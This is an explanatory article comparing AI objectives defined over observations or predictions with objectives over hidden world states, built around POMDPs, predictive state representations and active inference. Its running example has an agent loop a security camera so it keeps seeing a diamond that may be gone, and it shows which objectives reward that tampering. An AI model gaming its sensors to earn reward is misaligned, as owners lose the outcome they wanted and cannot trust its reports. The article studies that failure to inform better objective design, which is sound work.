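# Should AI objectives be defined over observable predictions or over latent world states?

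## What does it mean to define an objective over predictions or over states?

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the quantity that a system chooses its actions to increase, or that developers use to correct the system during training. Every objective has a domain, which is the kind of thing it scores. A chess program's objective scores finished games, and the program can read the result off the board. A system that acts in the wider world receives only sensor readings, which depend on the state of the world but are distinct from it. Its designers can therefore score either the readings or the state of the world that produces them.

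An observation-based objective scores sensor readings, or the system's predictions of them. A state-based objective scores the hidden, or latent, state, meaning the condition of the world that produces the observations and that the system can only estimate. For a robot that sweeps floors, "no dirt in the camera image" is an observation-based objective and "no dirt on the floor" is a state-based one. The choice between them matters little while the camera works and points at the floor, but it matters much more once the robot can turn the camera to the wall and meet the observation-based objective without cleaning.

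Two frameworks are relevant to this choice. Partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which computer scientists adopted from operations research, describe a world through explicit hidden states. Predictive state representations (PSRs), which date from 2001, describe the same world through probabilities of future observations, without hidden states.

### The guarded diamond

A small example illustrates both theories. A diamond is either on its pedestal or gone, and an agent, the system that chooses actions, sees the pedestal only through a camera. The camera is either working, in which case it shows whether the diamond is there, or looped, meaning it replays old footage that always shows the diamond.

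At the first step, the agent either guards the diamond or loops the camera. If it guards, the camera keeps working and the diamond is present afterwards with probability 0.9. If it loops the camera, that probability is 0.5. From then on nothing changes, and the agent can only watch, receiving one image per step. In a variant of the example, the agent can also inspect the pedestal, which always reveals whether the diamond is there.

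| Hidden state | Camera image | Result of inspection (variant only) |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera working | Diamond | Present |
| Diamond gone, camera working | Empty pedestal | Gone |
| Diamond present, camera looped | Diamond | Present |
| Diamond gone, camera looped | Diamond | Gone |

Three of the four hidden states produce the same image, and in one of those three the diamond is gone.

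### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard definition of a POMDP comes from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. It has six parts:

- a set of states *S*, here the four rows of the table;
- a set of actions *A*, here guard, loop and watch, with inspect in the variant;
- a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′;
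- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), a number for taking action *a* in state *s*;
- a set of possible observations, here the two kinds of image and, in the variant, the two results of inspection;
- an observation function *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*), the probability of observation *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*′.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. In a textbook POMDP, the reward function takes states as input, so the POMDP's objective is already defined over states.

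The agent never observes the state directly. It has only its history, the full sequence of past actions and observations, from which it can compute a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states. It needs a distribution rather than a single best guess because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, an agent that is lost may do best to ask for directions or read a map, and it can choose such actions sensibly only if it keeps track of how uncertain it is. If the agent computes the distribution correctly, the history adds no further information about the current state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

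After each action and observation, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into a new belief *b*′:

*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × Σ*ₛ* *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before accounting for the new observation. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which that observation was likely. The divisor makes the probabilities add up to 1.

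In the diamond example, the belief state after guarding assigns 0.9 to "present, working" and 0.1 to "gone, working". Watching doesn't change the state, so the sum leaves these probabilities unchanged. If the first image shows the diamond, that image has probability 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The numerators are therefore 0.9 and 0, the divisor is 0.9, and the probability that the diamond is present rises to 1. After looping, the belief state assigns 0.5 to each of the two looped states. A diamond image has probability 1 in both, so the probabilities stay at 0.5 however many diamond images follow.

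Failing to see something can also be informative. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of the identical squares. When it tries to move east, it goes east with probability 0.9 and west otherwise, and it stays in place if a wall at the end of the corridor blocks it. If it tries to move east once and doesn't see the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such attempt they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736, so the agent probably started in square four and is still there, although it has seen nothing that distinguishes that square from squares one and two.

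Both calculations take *T* and *O* as given. A belief state is only as good as the model the agent uses to compute it, and someone has to supply that model or find a way to learn it.

### Predictions in place of hidden states

In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed modelling a system with tests instead of hidden states. A test is a possible future sequence of actions and observations, such as "watch, and see the diamond", and its prediction is the probability that those observations follow if the agent takes those actions. Someone who could predict the outcome of every possible test would know everything about how the system behaves.

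There are infinitely many tests, so the practical matter is whether a short list of them can stand in for the rest. A set of tests forms a PSR if its predictions after any history *h* are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they determine the prediction of every other test *t*. In the linear version, on which nearly all of the theory rests, one multiplies the listed predictions by fixed weights and adds them up:

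P(*t* | *h*) = *p*(*h*) · *m*ₜ

Here *p*(*h*) is the list of predictions after history *h*, and the weights *m*ₜ depend on the test but not on the history. To update the prediction for a test after a new action *a* and observation *o*, we divide the old probability of "*a*, *o*, then the test" by the old probability of "*a*, *o*". In the diamond example, the predicted probability of a diamond image after guarding is 0.9. The probability of two diamond images in a row is also 0.9, because nothing changes between them, so after the first arrives, the prediction for the second is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1. The arithmetic matches the belief update, but every quantity in it is the probability of an image.

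How long must the list be? Singh, James and Rudary, in *Predictive State Representations*, gave the cleanest answer in 2004. They imagined an infinite table, the system-dynamics matrix, with a row for every history, a column for every test, and in each cell the probability of that test after that history. The rank of the table is the largest number of columns of which none is a weighted sum of the others. Any set of that many independent columns supplies the core tests, and their predictions are the state of the PSR. For the diamond, a corner of the table looks like this, with the belief that the diamond is present added for comparison:

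| History | Watch, see diamond | Watch, see empty pedestal | Inspect, find diamond (variant) | Belief that diamond is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Guard, then a diamond image | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guard, then an empty image | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loop, then a diamond image | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the agent can only watch, the rank after the first step is 2, and the two watching tests are core tests. Longer sequences of watching add nothing, because every image repeats the one before. So two predictions replace four hidden states. An agent that guarded and then saw the diamond has the predictions (1, 0), and so does an agent that looped the camera. The diamond is certainly there in the first case and there half the time in the second, but the PSR does not record this difference because no amount of watching would reveal it. If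 the agent can also inspect, the rank rises to 3 and the PSR records the difference. The rank never reaches 4, because a present diamond yields the same image and the same inspection result whether the camera is working or looped.

The rank cannot exceed the number of hidden states. Littman and colleagues proved that any system with a finite POMDP model has a linear PSR with no more tests than the smallest such model has states. For each test, they list its chance of success from each hidden state. With *n* hidden states, every list has *n* entries, so at most *n* lists can be linearly independent. In the diamond example, reading down the table of hidden states gives the list (1, 0, 1, 1) for "watch, see diamond".

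PSRs can model some systems that no POMDP with finitely many hidden states can reproduce. Singh and colleagues cite one of rank 3, constructed by Herbert Jaeger. PSRs can do this because their weights may be negative, whereas a POMDP must use probabilities throughout. So if the only aim is to predict observations, dropping the hidden states loses nothing.

A PSR is sometimes also smaller than the equivalent POMDP. Littman and colleagues give an example with five positions in a row. A "float" action moves the system one position left or right at random, and a "reset" action sends it to the right-hand end. The only informative observation is a 1 when the agent resets a system that is already at that end. Starting there, the probability that a reset gives a 1 is 1 with no floats, 0.5 after one or two, and 0.375 after three or four, and it continues to fall towards 0.2. A model that remembers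 only a fixed number of recent steps cannot track this probability through an arbitrarily long run of floats. A linear PSR needs five tests, but a PSR with a nonlinear update needs only two, the chance of a 1 on resetting now and the chance of a 1 on floating once and then resetting. The saving can be much larger. Singh and colleagues report a rotating register of *k* bits, only one of them visible, for which a POMDP needs 2*ᵏ* states and a nonlinear PSR needs *k* + 1 tests.

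The main motive, though, was learning, and compactness was secondary. At the time, most users of POMDPs assumed a perfect model and estimated only the state. Littman and colleagues judged that algorithms that tried to learn the model too were good only for tuning parameters that were already roughly right. Hidden states start out interchangeable and the data don't label them, so the learning process easily settles on a poor assignment. A test specifies which actions to take and which observations to look for, so one can estimate its probability by trying it. Littman and colleagues therefore wanted representations "grounded in data", though they left the learning itself to future work.

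Later work has largely confirmed that hope. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that is now usual. The agent acts at random while we count how often each sequence of observations follows each sequence of actions. We then arrange the frequencies in a table of pasts against futures and factor it with standard linear algebra. The resulting model predicts observations well, but its internal numbers are the hidden-state quantities mixed together by an unknown linear transformation, so no single number stands for "diamond present".

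Tests also appear in newer arguments about what a competent agent must contain. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers an agent that has to bet on whether a test will succeed. Its regret is the share of the best attainable success rate that it forgoes. Nayebi proves that an agent with low average regret over many such bets must have a memory that separates histories whose tests have clearly different odds. Earlier authors had shown that predictive state is sufficient for good control, and Nayebi's theorem shows that it is also necessary. The theorem covers only distinctions that the tests can detect, so it does not require an agent that can only watch to remember whether a run of diamond images came from a working camera or a looped one.

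### What an objective can score

A PSR models a system but doesn't include an objective. Littman and colleagues stated that they considered only predicting a system, not controlling it, and they included no reward. Someone who wants an agent to act must add a score, and there are four natural places to attach it.

| Domain | What receives the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The present or predicted sensor reading | One point for every image that shows the diamond |
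| History | The whole sequence of actions and observations | One point for every image that shows the diamond, if the agent has never looped the camera |
| Belief | The agent's own probability distribution over hidden states | The probability that the agent assigns to "diamond present" |
| Hidden state | The condition of the world | One point for every step at which the diamond is on the pedestal |

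The examples sound similar but do not all rank the agent's two options the same way. Counting images gives an expected score per step of 0.9 for guarding and 1 for looping, so the agent has an incentive to loop the camera. Counting steps with the diamond in place gives 0.9 for guarding and 0.5 for looping. The history-based score gives 0.9 and 0. It can score looping at 0 without referring to where the diamond actually is, because the history includes the agent's own actions.

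The online essay *Utility versus Reward function* observes that reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, usually uses reward functions on sequences of actions and observations, while much of the AI safety literature uses utility functions on states of the world. It recommends writing a utility function when one knows which outcomes are ideal, and a reward function when one knows the best local actions but not necessarily where they should lead. The essay also shows that each can be converted into the other under ideal conditions, with a perfect reasoner and a fixed number of steps.

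The line between belief and hidden state is the easiest to miss, because a planner that cares about hidden states has to work through its beliefs. It cannot look up *R*(*s*, *a*), so it uses the average of *R* over its belief state:

ρ(*b*, *a*) = Σ*ₛ* *b*(*s*) *R*(*s*, *a*)

Kaelbling and colleagues noted that this looks odd because the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good ...". They judged this harmless as long as the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model, because the probabilities in *b* are then the true frequencies and ρ is the true expected reward.

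Belief-based and state-based objectives can give different scores when the agent's model is wrong. Suppose the model leaves out the possibility of a looped camera feed and treats every image as truthful. The agent loops the camera, sees the diamond, and updates its belief that the diamond is there to 1, but in half of such runs the pedestal is bare. A belief-based objective gives a full score in every run. A state-based objective gives a full score only in the runs where the diamond is still there, whatever the agent believes.

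### The planner's score and the training signal

The word "objective" is also used in two different ways, and arguments about domains become confused when the parties have different uses in mind. In the work on POMDPs, an objective is a score that a planner computes. The agent uses a model to work out the expected total reward of each course of action it considers and takes the best, so it chooses directly by whatever the reward function scores.

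In most modern machine learning, a process outside the system produces a numerical reward after the system has acted, and a training algorithm uses it to adjust the system's parameters so that well-scored behaviour becomes more frequent. The system need not compute or represent the reward. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) notes that rewards are often available during training and absent when the system is in use. In a simulator, developers can therefore read the diamond's position directly and base the reward on it, so the reward depends on the hidden state even though the agent only ever receives images.

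A training signal defined over observations can produce an agent that plans for states, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose developers give an agent one point per camera image of a diamond, in training runs where the camera feed cannot be looped. An agent that plans for diamond images and an agent that plans for diamonds would both guard the diamond and earn the same reward. The reward therefore doesn't determine which of the two the developers get, or whether they get a planner at all rather than a set of habits. If they add runs where looping is possible, the agent that plans for images can earn more, and training will tend to favour it, provided that looping actually occurs in some run and can be reinforced. An argument for state-based objectives can therefore be about what trained systems should plan for or about what their trainers should measure, and evidence for one is not automatically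 evidence for the other.

### The first attraction of each

An agent can check its own predictions. If its model gives a 0.9 probability of a diamond image after guarding, the agent can guard a few hundred times and count how often the image appears. Sutton's *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001) argues more generally that an AI system can build up and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge without human help. Sutton contrasts such a system with large hand-built databases, which contain statements such as "Birds have wings" but have no way to test them. He applies the argument only to what a system knows. It is strong there but weaker for goals, because a person can want something that is hard to verify.

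Designers usually have states in mind when they set an objective. The owner of the diamond wants the diamond, and values footage of it only as evidence. Goals about states are also easier to write down and revise. Baisero and Amato call the direct design of rewards on a PSR's predictions "extremely unintuitive" compared with rewards on states, and Shaw and colleagues add that a model with explicit transitions and observations can be given a new goal after it has been learned, whereas a PSR has to be relearned for the new task. Baisero and Amato also proved that some rewards on hidden states have no equivalent on predictions, so the difficulty is more than a matter of notation.

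## Can a goal about hidden states be rewritten as a goal about predictions?

Anyone with a fixed, correct model can rewrite a goal about hidden states as a goal about histories, and an agent that maximises expected score will act the same under either goal. Rewriting it as a goal about the predictions in a predictive state representation (PSR) is harder. Those predictions summarise the history only to forecast observations, and a goal may depend on something that doesn't affect any forecast.

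### From states to histories

The rewriting uses the average that a POMDP planner already takes over its belief state. After history *h* the agent has the belief *b*(*h*), and the expected reward for action *a* is

*R*(*h*, *a*) = *b*(*h*) · *R*(·, *a*)

The dot stands for the belief-weighted sum. Hidden states appear only on the right-hand side. We could compute the sum in advance for every possible history and give the agent a table of the results, which would contain no hidden states.

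If the agent earns one point for each step the diamond is on the pedestal, each entry is the probability that the diamond is there, such as 0.9 after guarding and 0.5 after looping.

Kaelbling and colleagues state the general result that the best policy for these averaged rewards, combined with a correct belief update, is also the best policy for the original rewards on states. The method extends to goals that don't divide into steps, such as "the diamond never leaves the pedestal", if we average the score over every sequence of hidden states that the history leaves possible. Some theorists define rewards on histories from the start and never mention states. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) treats a POMDP as a black box with inputs and outputs, and its reward as a function of the history and the action.

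The equivalence holds only on average and only for one model. In a single run after looping, the state-based score is either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, whereas the table gives 0.5 each time. The table also depends on the model's probabilities. If the diamond turns out to survive a looped camera with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, every table entry that follows looping is wrong, while the state-based objective stays the same and the agent only has to correct its belief.

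With two actions and two observations at each step, there are about a million histories of length ten, so a practical agent needs a summary of the history. The predictive state is the summary that doesn't refer to hidden states.

### What the predictive state leaves out

Baisero and Amato relate the two summaries through a single matrix. Its columns are the core tests' lists of success chances from each hidden state, which they call outcome vectors. This outcome matrix, *U*, has one row per state and one column per core test. Then

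*p*(*h*) = *b*(*h*) *U*

Each prediction is the average of one column of *U*, weighted by the belief. If *U* has as many independent columns as there are states, we can recover the belief from the predictions. If it has fewer, different beliefs can lead to the same predictions, so the predictive state doesn't determine the agent's belief.

The four hidden states in the diamond example are, in order, present-working, gone-working, present-looped and gone-looped. If the agent can only watch, the outcome vector of "watch, see diamond" is (1, 0, 1, 1), and that of "watch, see empty pedestal" is (0, 1, 0, 0). An agent that guarded and then saw the diamond has the same predictive state, (1, 0), as an agent that looped the camera, but the expected reward is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. No function of the predictive state can therefore give both expected rewards.

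Baisero and Amato generalize this in Proposition 1, which states that for a given POMDP and its PSR, there may be no function, linear or otherwise, from the predictive state to the expected reward. Their proof uses an extreme case, a world with many states and many actions but only one possible observation. Every test in this world succeeds with certainty, so one test is enough for a core set and the predictive state is always 1. The agent's actions can still change its belief about the hidden state, and with it the expected reward. For example, if an agent's camera shows a diamond whatever happens, its forecasts will be perfect whether it guards the diamond or neglects it.

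### Which rewards a PSR can express

Planning algorithms for PSRs use linear rewards, which attach a fixed weight to each core test and add up the weighted predictions. For these, Baisero and Amato give an exact condition in their Theorem 1. A reward on hidden states has an equivalent on predictions if and only if it lies in the column space of *U*, meaning that some weights *w* satisfy

*R* = *U* *w*

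We can think of each weight as the amount a bet pays if a particular test succeeds, and a negative weight as a bet against the test. The reward can be expressed in terms of predictions when a single combination of these bets has an average payout equal to the reward in every hidden state.

A goal about hidden states can't always be rewritten as a goal about predictions, even when each state gives a different prediction. Suppose someone draws one of three coins and tosses it once. One always lands tails, one is fair, and one always lands heads, so the probabilities of heads are 0, 0.5 and 1. An agent that is sure it has the fair coin predicts heads with probability 0.5. So does an agent that has ruled out the fair coin and considers the other two equally likely. A reward for holding the fair coin therefore can't be expressed in terms of the predicted probability of heads. If the same coin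 is tossed twice, the reward can be expressed. Only the fair coin can land heads and then tails, and it does so a quarter of the time, so a reward of 4 for that sequence has an expected value of 1 with the fair coin and 0 with the others.

The proof is short. After history *h*, the PSR's reward minus the true expected reward is *b*(*h*) · (*Uw* − *R*), which is zero for every belief if *Uw* = *R*. For the converse, Baisero and Amato assume that the agent can reach every state, which is slightly too weak. Consider a world with two states and one observation, where the agent's belief always gives each state probability one half. A reward of (1, 0) lies outside the column space, yet a constant 0.5 reproduces its expected value. The converse requires that the agent can hold enough different beliefs for the error to be nonzero for at least one of them. The diamond example meets this condition,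 as the two agents with the predictive state (1, 0) show.

A PSR with as many core tests as there are states can express every reward over those states. The compact PSRs that people admire have fewer core tests than states, so they can express only some of these rewards. The diamond example has two core tests and four states, so the expressible rewards form a plane in a four-dimensional space.

The owner's reward is not in that plane. It gives one point for each step with the diamond in place, so as a reward on states it is (1, 0, 1, 0). Weights *x* and *y* on the two watching tests produce the reward (*x*, *y*, *x*, *x*), whose third and fourth entries are always equal, but the owner's are 1 and 0.

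If an approximation is enough, Theorem 2 of Baisero and Amato gives the weights that minimize the total squared error over the states. These weights are *U*⁺*R*, where *U*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *U*, a standard substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. No row of *U* has nonzero entries in both columns, so we can find each weight separately by multiplying the reward by the column entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by the sum of the column's squared entries. This gives 2/3 for seeing the diamond and 0 for seeing the empty pedestal. Multiplying *U* by the weights gives a reward on states, which we can compare with the original.

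| Reward | Present, working | Gone, working | Present, looped | Gone, looped | Value of guarding | Value of looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point per step with the diamond in place | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Best approximation on predictions | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| One point per image of the diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The approximation reverses the owner's ranking. It equals two thirds of the reward for images, so the closest we can get to "keep the diamond" by weighting the available predictions is a scaled-down version of "keep seeing the diamond".

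Other weights don't help. Guarding is worth 0.9*x* + 0.1*y* and looping is worth *x*, so guarding scores higher only if *y* is greater than *x*, which means weighting an image of the empty pedestal more heavily than an image of the diamond. A nonlinear formula could favour guarding at the first watching step, when the predictions are still 0.9 and 0.1. But once the first image arrives, the predictions are all 0 or 1, and the same inequality applies.

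If the agent can also inspect the pedestal, "inspect, find diamond" becomes a third core test, with the outcome vector (1, 0, 1, 0), which is the same as the owner's reward. The weights are then 0, 0 and 1, and the objective is the predicted probability that an inspection would find the diamond, which is 0.9 after guarding and 0.5 after looping. The agent can be scored this way without inspecting anything. Whether a PSR can express the goal therefore depends on whether the agent can inspect the pedestal, even though being able to inspect it doesn't change the diamond or what its owner wants.

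Even then, some goals cannot be rewritten as goals about predictions. Suppose the owner also cares whether the camera is working, and assigns the values (1, 1, 0, 0). Every outcome vector has the same first and third entries, so no weights can produce a 1 in the first place and a 0 in the third. This is also why the rank is only 3.

### The translation in the other direction

In the reverse direction, a goal about predictions can always be rewritten as a goal about hidden states, as long as some finite POMDP describes the system. This is Corollary 1 of Baisero and Amato: for any weights *w* on predictions, *Uw* is a reward on hidden states with the same expected value after every history. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, derives a similar result for rewards on the next observation. Averaging the reward over the observations that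 each next state tends to produce, and then over the next states that the action may lead to, gives an ordinary reward on states and actions.

State-based objectives are therefore the larger class, and they include the ones that score predictions. This means an agent may still loop the camera even if its objective is defined over states of the world. For example, the reward (1, 0, 1, 1), which gives one point per image of the diamond, is a valid reward on hidden states, and an agent that maximises it will loop the camera. Defining objectives over states makes it possible to write down the owner's goal, but someone still has to specify that goal correctly.

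### How much the failure costs

Baisero and Amato also tested problems that nobody had built to make this point. They checked 63 small POMDPs against Theorem 1, 60 of them from a long-standing public repository, and eight failed the check.

One of the eight, load/unload, shows what goes wrong. An agent moves left and right along a corridor of five cells. It picks up a load at one end if it has none, and drops it at the other. It earns a point each time. Its only observation is whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere between. There are ten hidden states, since the agent can be in any of five cells with or without a load, but the PSR has rank 5. Carrying a load never affects what the agent will observe next, so two states that differ only in the load have identical rows in *U*.

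The reward depends on that difference. It gives 1 for being at the loading end without a load and 0 for being there with one. The best approximation on predictions gives 0.5 in both cases, and does the same at the unloading end. The agent should shuttle back and forth to maximize the true reward, but to maximize the approximation it should walk to one end and stay there, collecting 0.5 per step. The history contains all the information the agent needs, because the end it visited last determines whether it has a load. The PSR drops this single bit of memory because no forecast depends on it.

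Baisero and Amato then computed policies with value iteration, which finds the best action by extending the planning horizon one step at a time. It converged in reasonable time on six of the eight failing problems. They ran each resulting policy, and a policy of random actions, for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The table gives the average returns under the true reward.

| Problem | Random actions | Policy planned on the true reward | Policy planned on the PSR approximation |
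|---|---|---|---|
| heaven/hell | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| load/unload | 1.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| paint | −4.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| parr | 4.3 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| stand-tiger | −122.3 | 49.2 | 0.0 |

In load/unload, the agent that plans using the approximation does worse on the actual task than one that moves at random. By the approximation's own measure, it scores 9.1, compared with 4.0 for random movement and 2.6 for the policy that solves the task. Baisero and Amato call such results catastrophic, which is a fair description of four of the six problems. The loss in parr is modest, and no loss can appear in line4-2goals because random actions score as well as planning there.

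The figure of 8 in 63 reflects how researchers wrote a set of small test problems, and is not an estimate of how often such failures would occur elsewhere. In most of these test problems, the reward goes with something the agent can detect sooner or later. The failures come from rewards for things that don't affect the agent's sensors, and a load that nobody can see is a very mild example.

### Adding the reward to the predictions

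Most work on control with PSRs has avoided the difficulty by making assumptions about the reward. Some authors assume that a suitable reward on predictions exists. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022), which proves guarantees for learning to act with a PSR, assumes that the reward at each step is a deterministic function of that step's observation and action. This allows a reward of one point per image of the diamond but excludes one point per step with the diamond in place.

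Other researchers let the agent observe its reward as one more sensor reading, so a PSR can predict rewards the same way it predicts images. Baisero and Amato object that this changes the problem, because an agent that sees its rewards can use them to work out the hidden state. In the diamond example, an agent that looped the camera footage could still tell from its score whether the diamond was there.

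Their own repair, the reward-predictive state representation or R-PSR, keeps the reward out of the agent's sight. It replaces tests with what they call intents. An intent is a test followed by one more action, and its value is the probability that the test succeeds multiplied by the expected reward for taking that action afterwards:

*r*(*qz* | *h*) = Pr(*q* | *h*) × *R*(*hq*, *z*)

Here *q* is the test, *z* is the final action, and *hq* is the history extended by the test. To keep ordinary predictions in the same framework, Baisero and Amato add a dummy action that the agent can never take, with a reward of 1 in every state. The value of an intent that ends in the dummy action is the probability of its test. The value of an intent with an empty test is the expected reward for acting now. The rest of the theory carries over, so the values of a core set of intents determine the values of all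 the others, and this set never needs more members than there are hidden states.

For an agent that can only watch the diamond, the core set consists of the two watching tests, each followed by the dummy action, and the bare action "watch", whose value is the expected reward. The three values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 after guarding, and 1, 0 and 0.5 after looping. The update is the same division as in an ordinary PSR. When an image of the diamond arrives, the expected reward becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 after guarding and 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5 after looping. These are the same numbers as with the inspection test, so the R-PSR in effect contains an inspection that the agent cannot perform.

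In the experiments, as the theory predicts, R-PSRs assign the same returns as the original POMDPs to every sequence of actions and observations, and policies planned with them score as well as those planned with the true reward, including a score of 4.5 in load/unload.

An agent can't estimate the 0.5 from observations alone. After looping, every image shows the diamond, whether the probability that it is still there is 0.9 or 0.1. Baisero and Amato find the core intents with a search that takes a complete POMDP as input, including rewards on hidden states, and they leave finding the intents from experience to future work. The finished R-PSR is free of hidden states, as they say, but building one requires information about rewards that observations alone don't supply. That information can come from someone who already has a model with hidden states, or from a training process that measures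 the reward in some other way. Whether an agent can learn such a goal without ever perceiving its reward is a separate problem.

Later theory keeps the same division. Ni and colleagues study encoders, functions that compress a history into a short internal code, and ask what a code must contain to be good for control. They list predicting the next observation and predicting the expected reward as separate conditions. They also prove that reward prediction sometimes needs no separate training. Suppose the code yields the value of each action, meaning the total future reward under the best policy, and also predicts the next code. The expected reward is then the value of acting now minus the discounted value expected at the next step. The information about reward still comes from the rewards themselves, because the agent learns action values from them.

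### Preferences over outcomes and over states

Researchers in active inference, a theory of perception and action with roots in neuroscience, face the same choice. They express a goal as a probability distribution that gives preferred outcomes high probability, and the agent picks actions that bring its predicted distribution close to the preferred one. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that the preferred distribution can cover either observations or states, and that designers need to specify it in advance because these agents generally cannot learn what they should do.

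The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a predicted distribution *Q* and a preferred distribution *P* it is

*D*(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q* ln(*Q* ÷ *P*)

It is zero when the two agree and large when *Q* gives substantial probability to something that *P* makes very unlikely. The primary result on the two kinds of preference is in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020):

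divergence over states = divergence over observations + expected divergence between posteriors

A posterior here is a distribution over states given an observation. The last term compares the agent's posterior after each observation with the posterior that would result if states followed the preferred distribution. A divergence is never negative, so the divergence over states is at least as large as the divergence over observations.

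*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) contains the tools for a quick proof. The divergence between the predicted and preferred joint distributions over states and observations can be split in two ways. Splitting by state first gives the divergence over states plus a term for the difference in how observations depend on states, which is zero if the two distributions share an observation model. Splitting by observation first gives the right-hand side of the identity. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes a shared observation model and shows that the bound still holds when "ambiguity" is added to both sides. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about the observation given the state, which active inference agents also try to reduce. In the diamond example it is zero, because the state determines the image.

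Suppose the owner's preferred distribution gives the diamond a 0.99 probability of being present and makes both camera states equally probable. The four states then get 0.495, 0.005, 0.495 and 0.005. The matching preference over images is 0.995 for a diamond and 0.005 for an empty pedestal. Lower divergence is better.

| | Guard | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence over states | 0.84 | 2.31 |
| Divergence over observations | 0.21 | 0.005 |
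| Expected divergence between posteriors | 0.63 | 2.30 |

The preference over states favours guarding and the preference over observations favours looping, even though the observation preference is exactly what the state preference implies. Guarding has the lowest upper bound, but looping has the lowest divergence over observations. This contradicts a literal reading of Champion and colleagues' statement that minimising the upper bound will also minimise the quantity it bounds. The bound guarantees only that an agent that comes close to its preferred states also comes close to its preferred observations.

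*Active inference on discrete state-spaces* recommends the observation version when the model is unknown or the set of states is still changing during learning. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) also recommends it when preferences can be stated only about outcomes. Both papers derive it from the state version by assuming that the divergence between posteriors is close to zero. After guarding, this divergence is 0.63, mostly because the preferred distribution allows for a looped camera while the agent knows that the camera works. After looping, it is 2.30, which is nearly all of the divergence over states. By dropping this term, the approximation ignores the fact that an image of the diamond would be excellent evidence in the world the owner wants but is worthless once the agent has looped the camera.

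In active inference, the divergence over observations plus ambiguity is equivalent to an objective with two parts, one for seeing preferred observations and one for gaining information about the hidden state. The information part helps the owner. Guarding scores about 0.33 on it, because the first image will show whether the diamond is there, while looping scores zero. When the owner's preference is weak, this difference can be enough to make the agent guard. For example, if the preferred probability of a present diamond is 0.90 instead of 0.99, the divergence over observations is 0.02 for guarding and 0.05 for looping. Wei shows that if we sharpen the preferences by a factor λ, the weight of information relative to reward falls to 1/λ. Making the agent care more about seeing the diamond therefore makes it more likely to loop the camera.

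Champion and colleagues also found a mismatch in the opposite direction. Suppose there are two states and two observations, and each state produces its own observation 60% of the time and the other one 40% of the time. If a designer wants the first observation 80% of the time, no distribution over states can produce that, because solving for one gives "probabilities" of 2 and −1. The result that every reward on predictions has an equivalent on states still holds, because rewards can be any numbers, whereas a preference in active inference has to be a probability distribution. Wei takes the logarithm of the observation preference, which turns it into a reward that can be translated into one on states.

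In the diamond example, the designer has the opposite problem, which is too many solutions. A preference for seeing the diamond 99.5% of the time fits the owner's preferred states, but it fits just as well with a preference for the diamond to be gone and the camera to show looped footage 99.5% of the time.

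## Can an agent learn to serve a goal it never directly perceives?

An agent can learn to serve a goal it never directly perceives if some experiment would show how well it is doing, even if the experiment is expensive and the agent seldom runs it. Otherwise, the agent has to rely on assumptions about its goal that experience cannot correct. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, worked out which goals fall into each case. One of her motivating examples is a donor in Dominica who pays for malaria prevention in Africa and usually never sees the result.

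### A goal that no experiment can inform

Kosoy's first example has three states and two actions, and every state produces the same observation. The agent starts in a state worth 0.5, and from then on each action takes it either to a good state worth 1 or to a bad state worth 0. In one possible world the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad one, and in the other world the actions are swapped. The agent knows what each state is worth, and it can switch actions at any step, so no mistake is permanent. But it never finds out which world it is in, because its observation is always the same.

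Converting the hidden reward into its expected value given the history might seem to help here. Kosoy confirms that this preserves the expected utility of every policy, meaning its expected total reward when a reward *n* steps ahead counts for γⁿ, with γ slightly below 1. It does not preserve regret, which is how learning theorists usually judge a learner:

regret = expected utility of an agent that knows the true environment from the start − expected utility of the learner

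Bayesian regret averages this difference over the environments the learner considers possible. A learner succeeds if its regret per step shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1 and the future counts for more.

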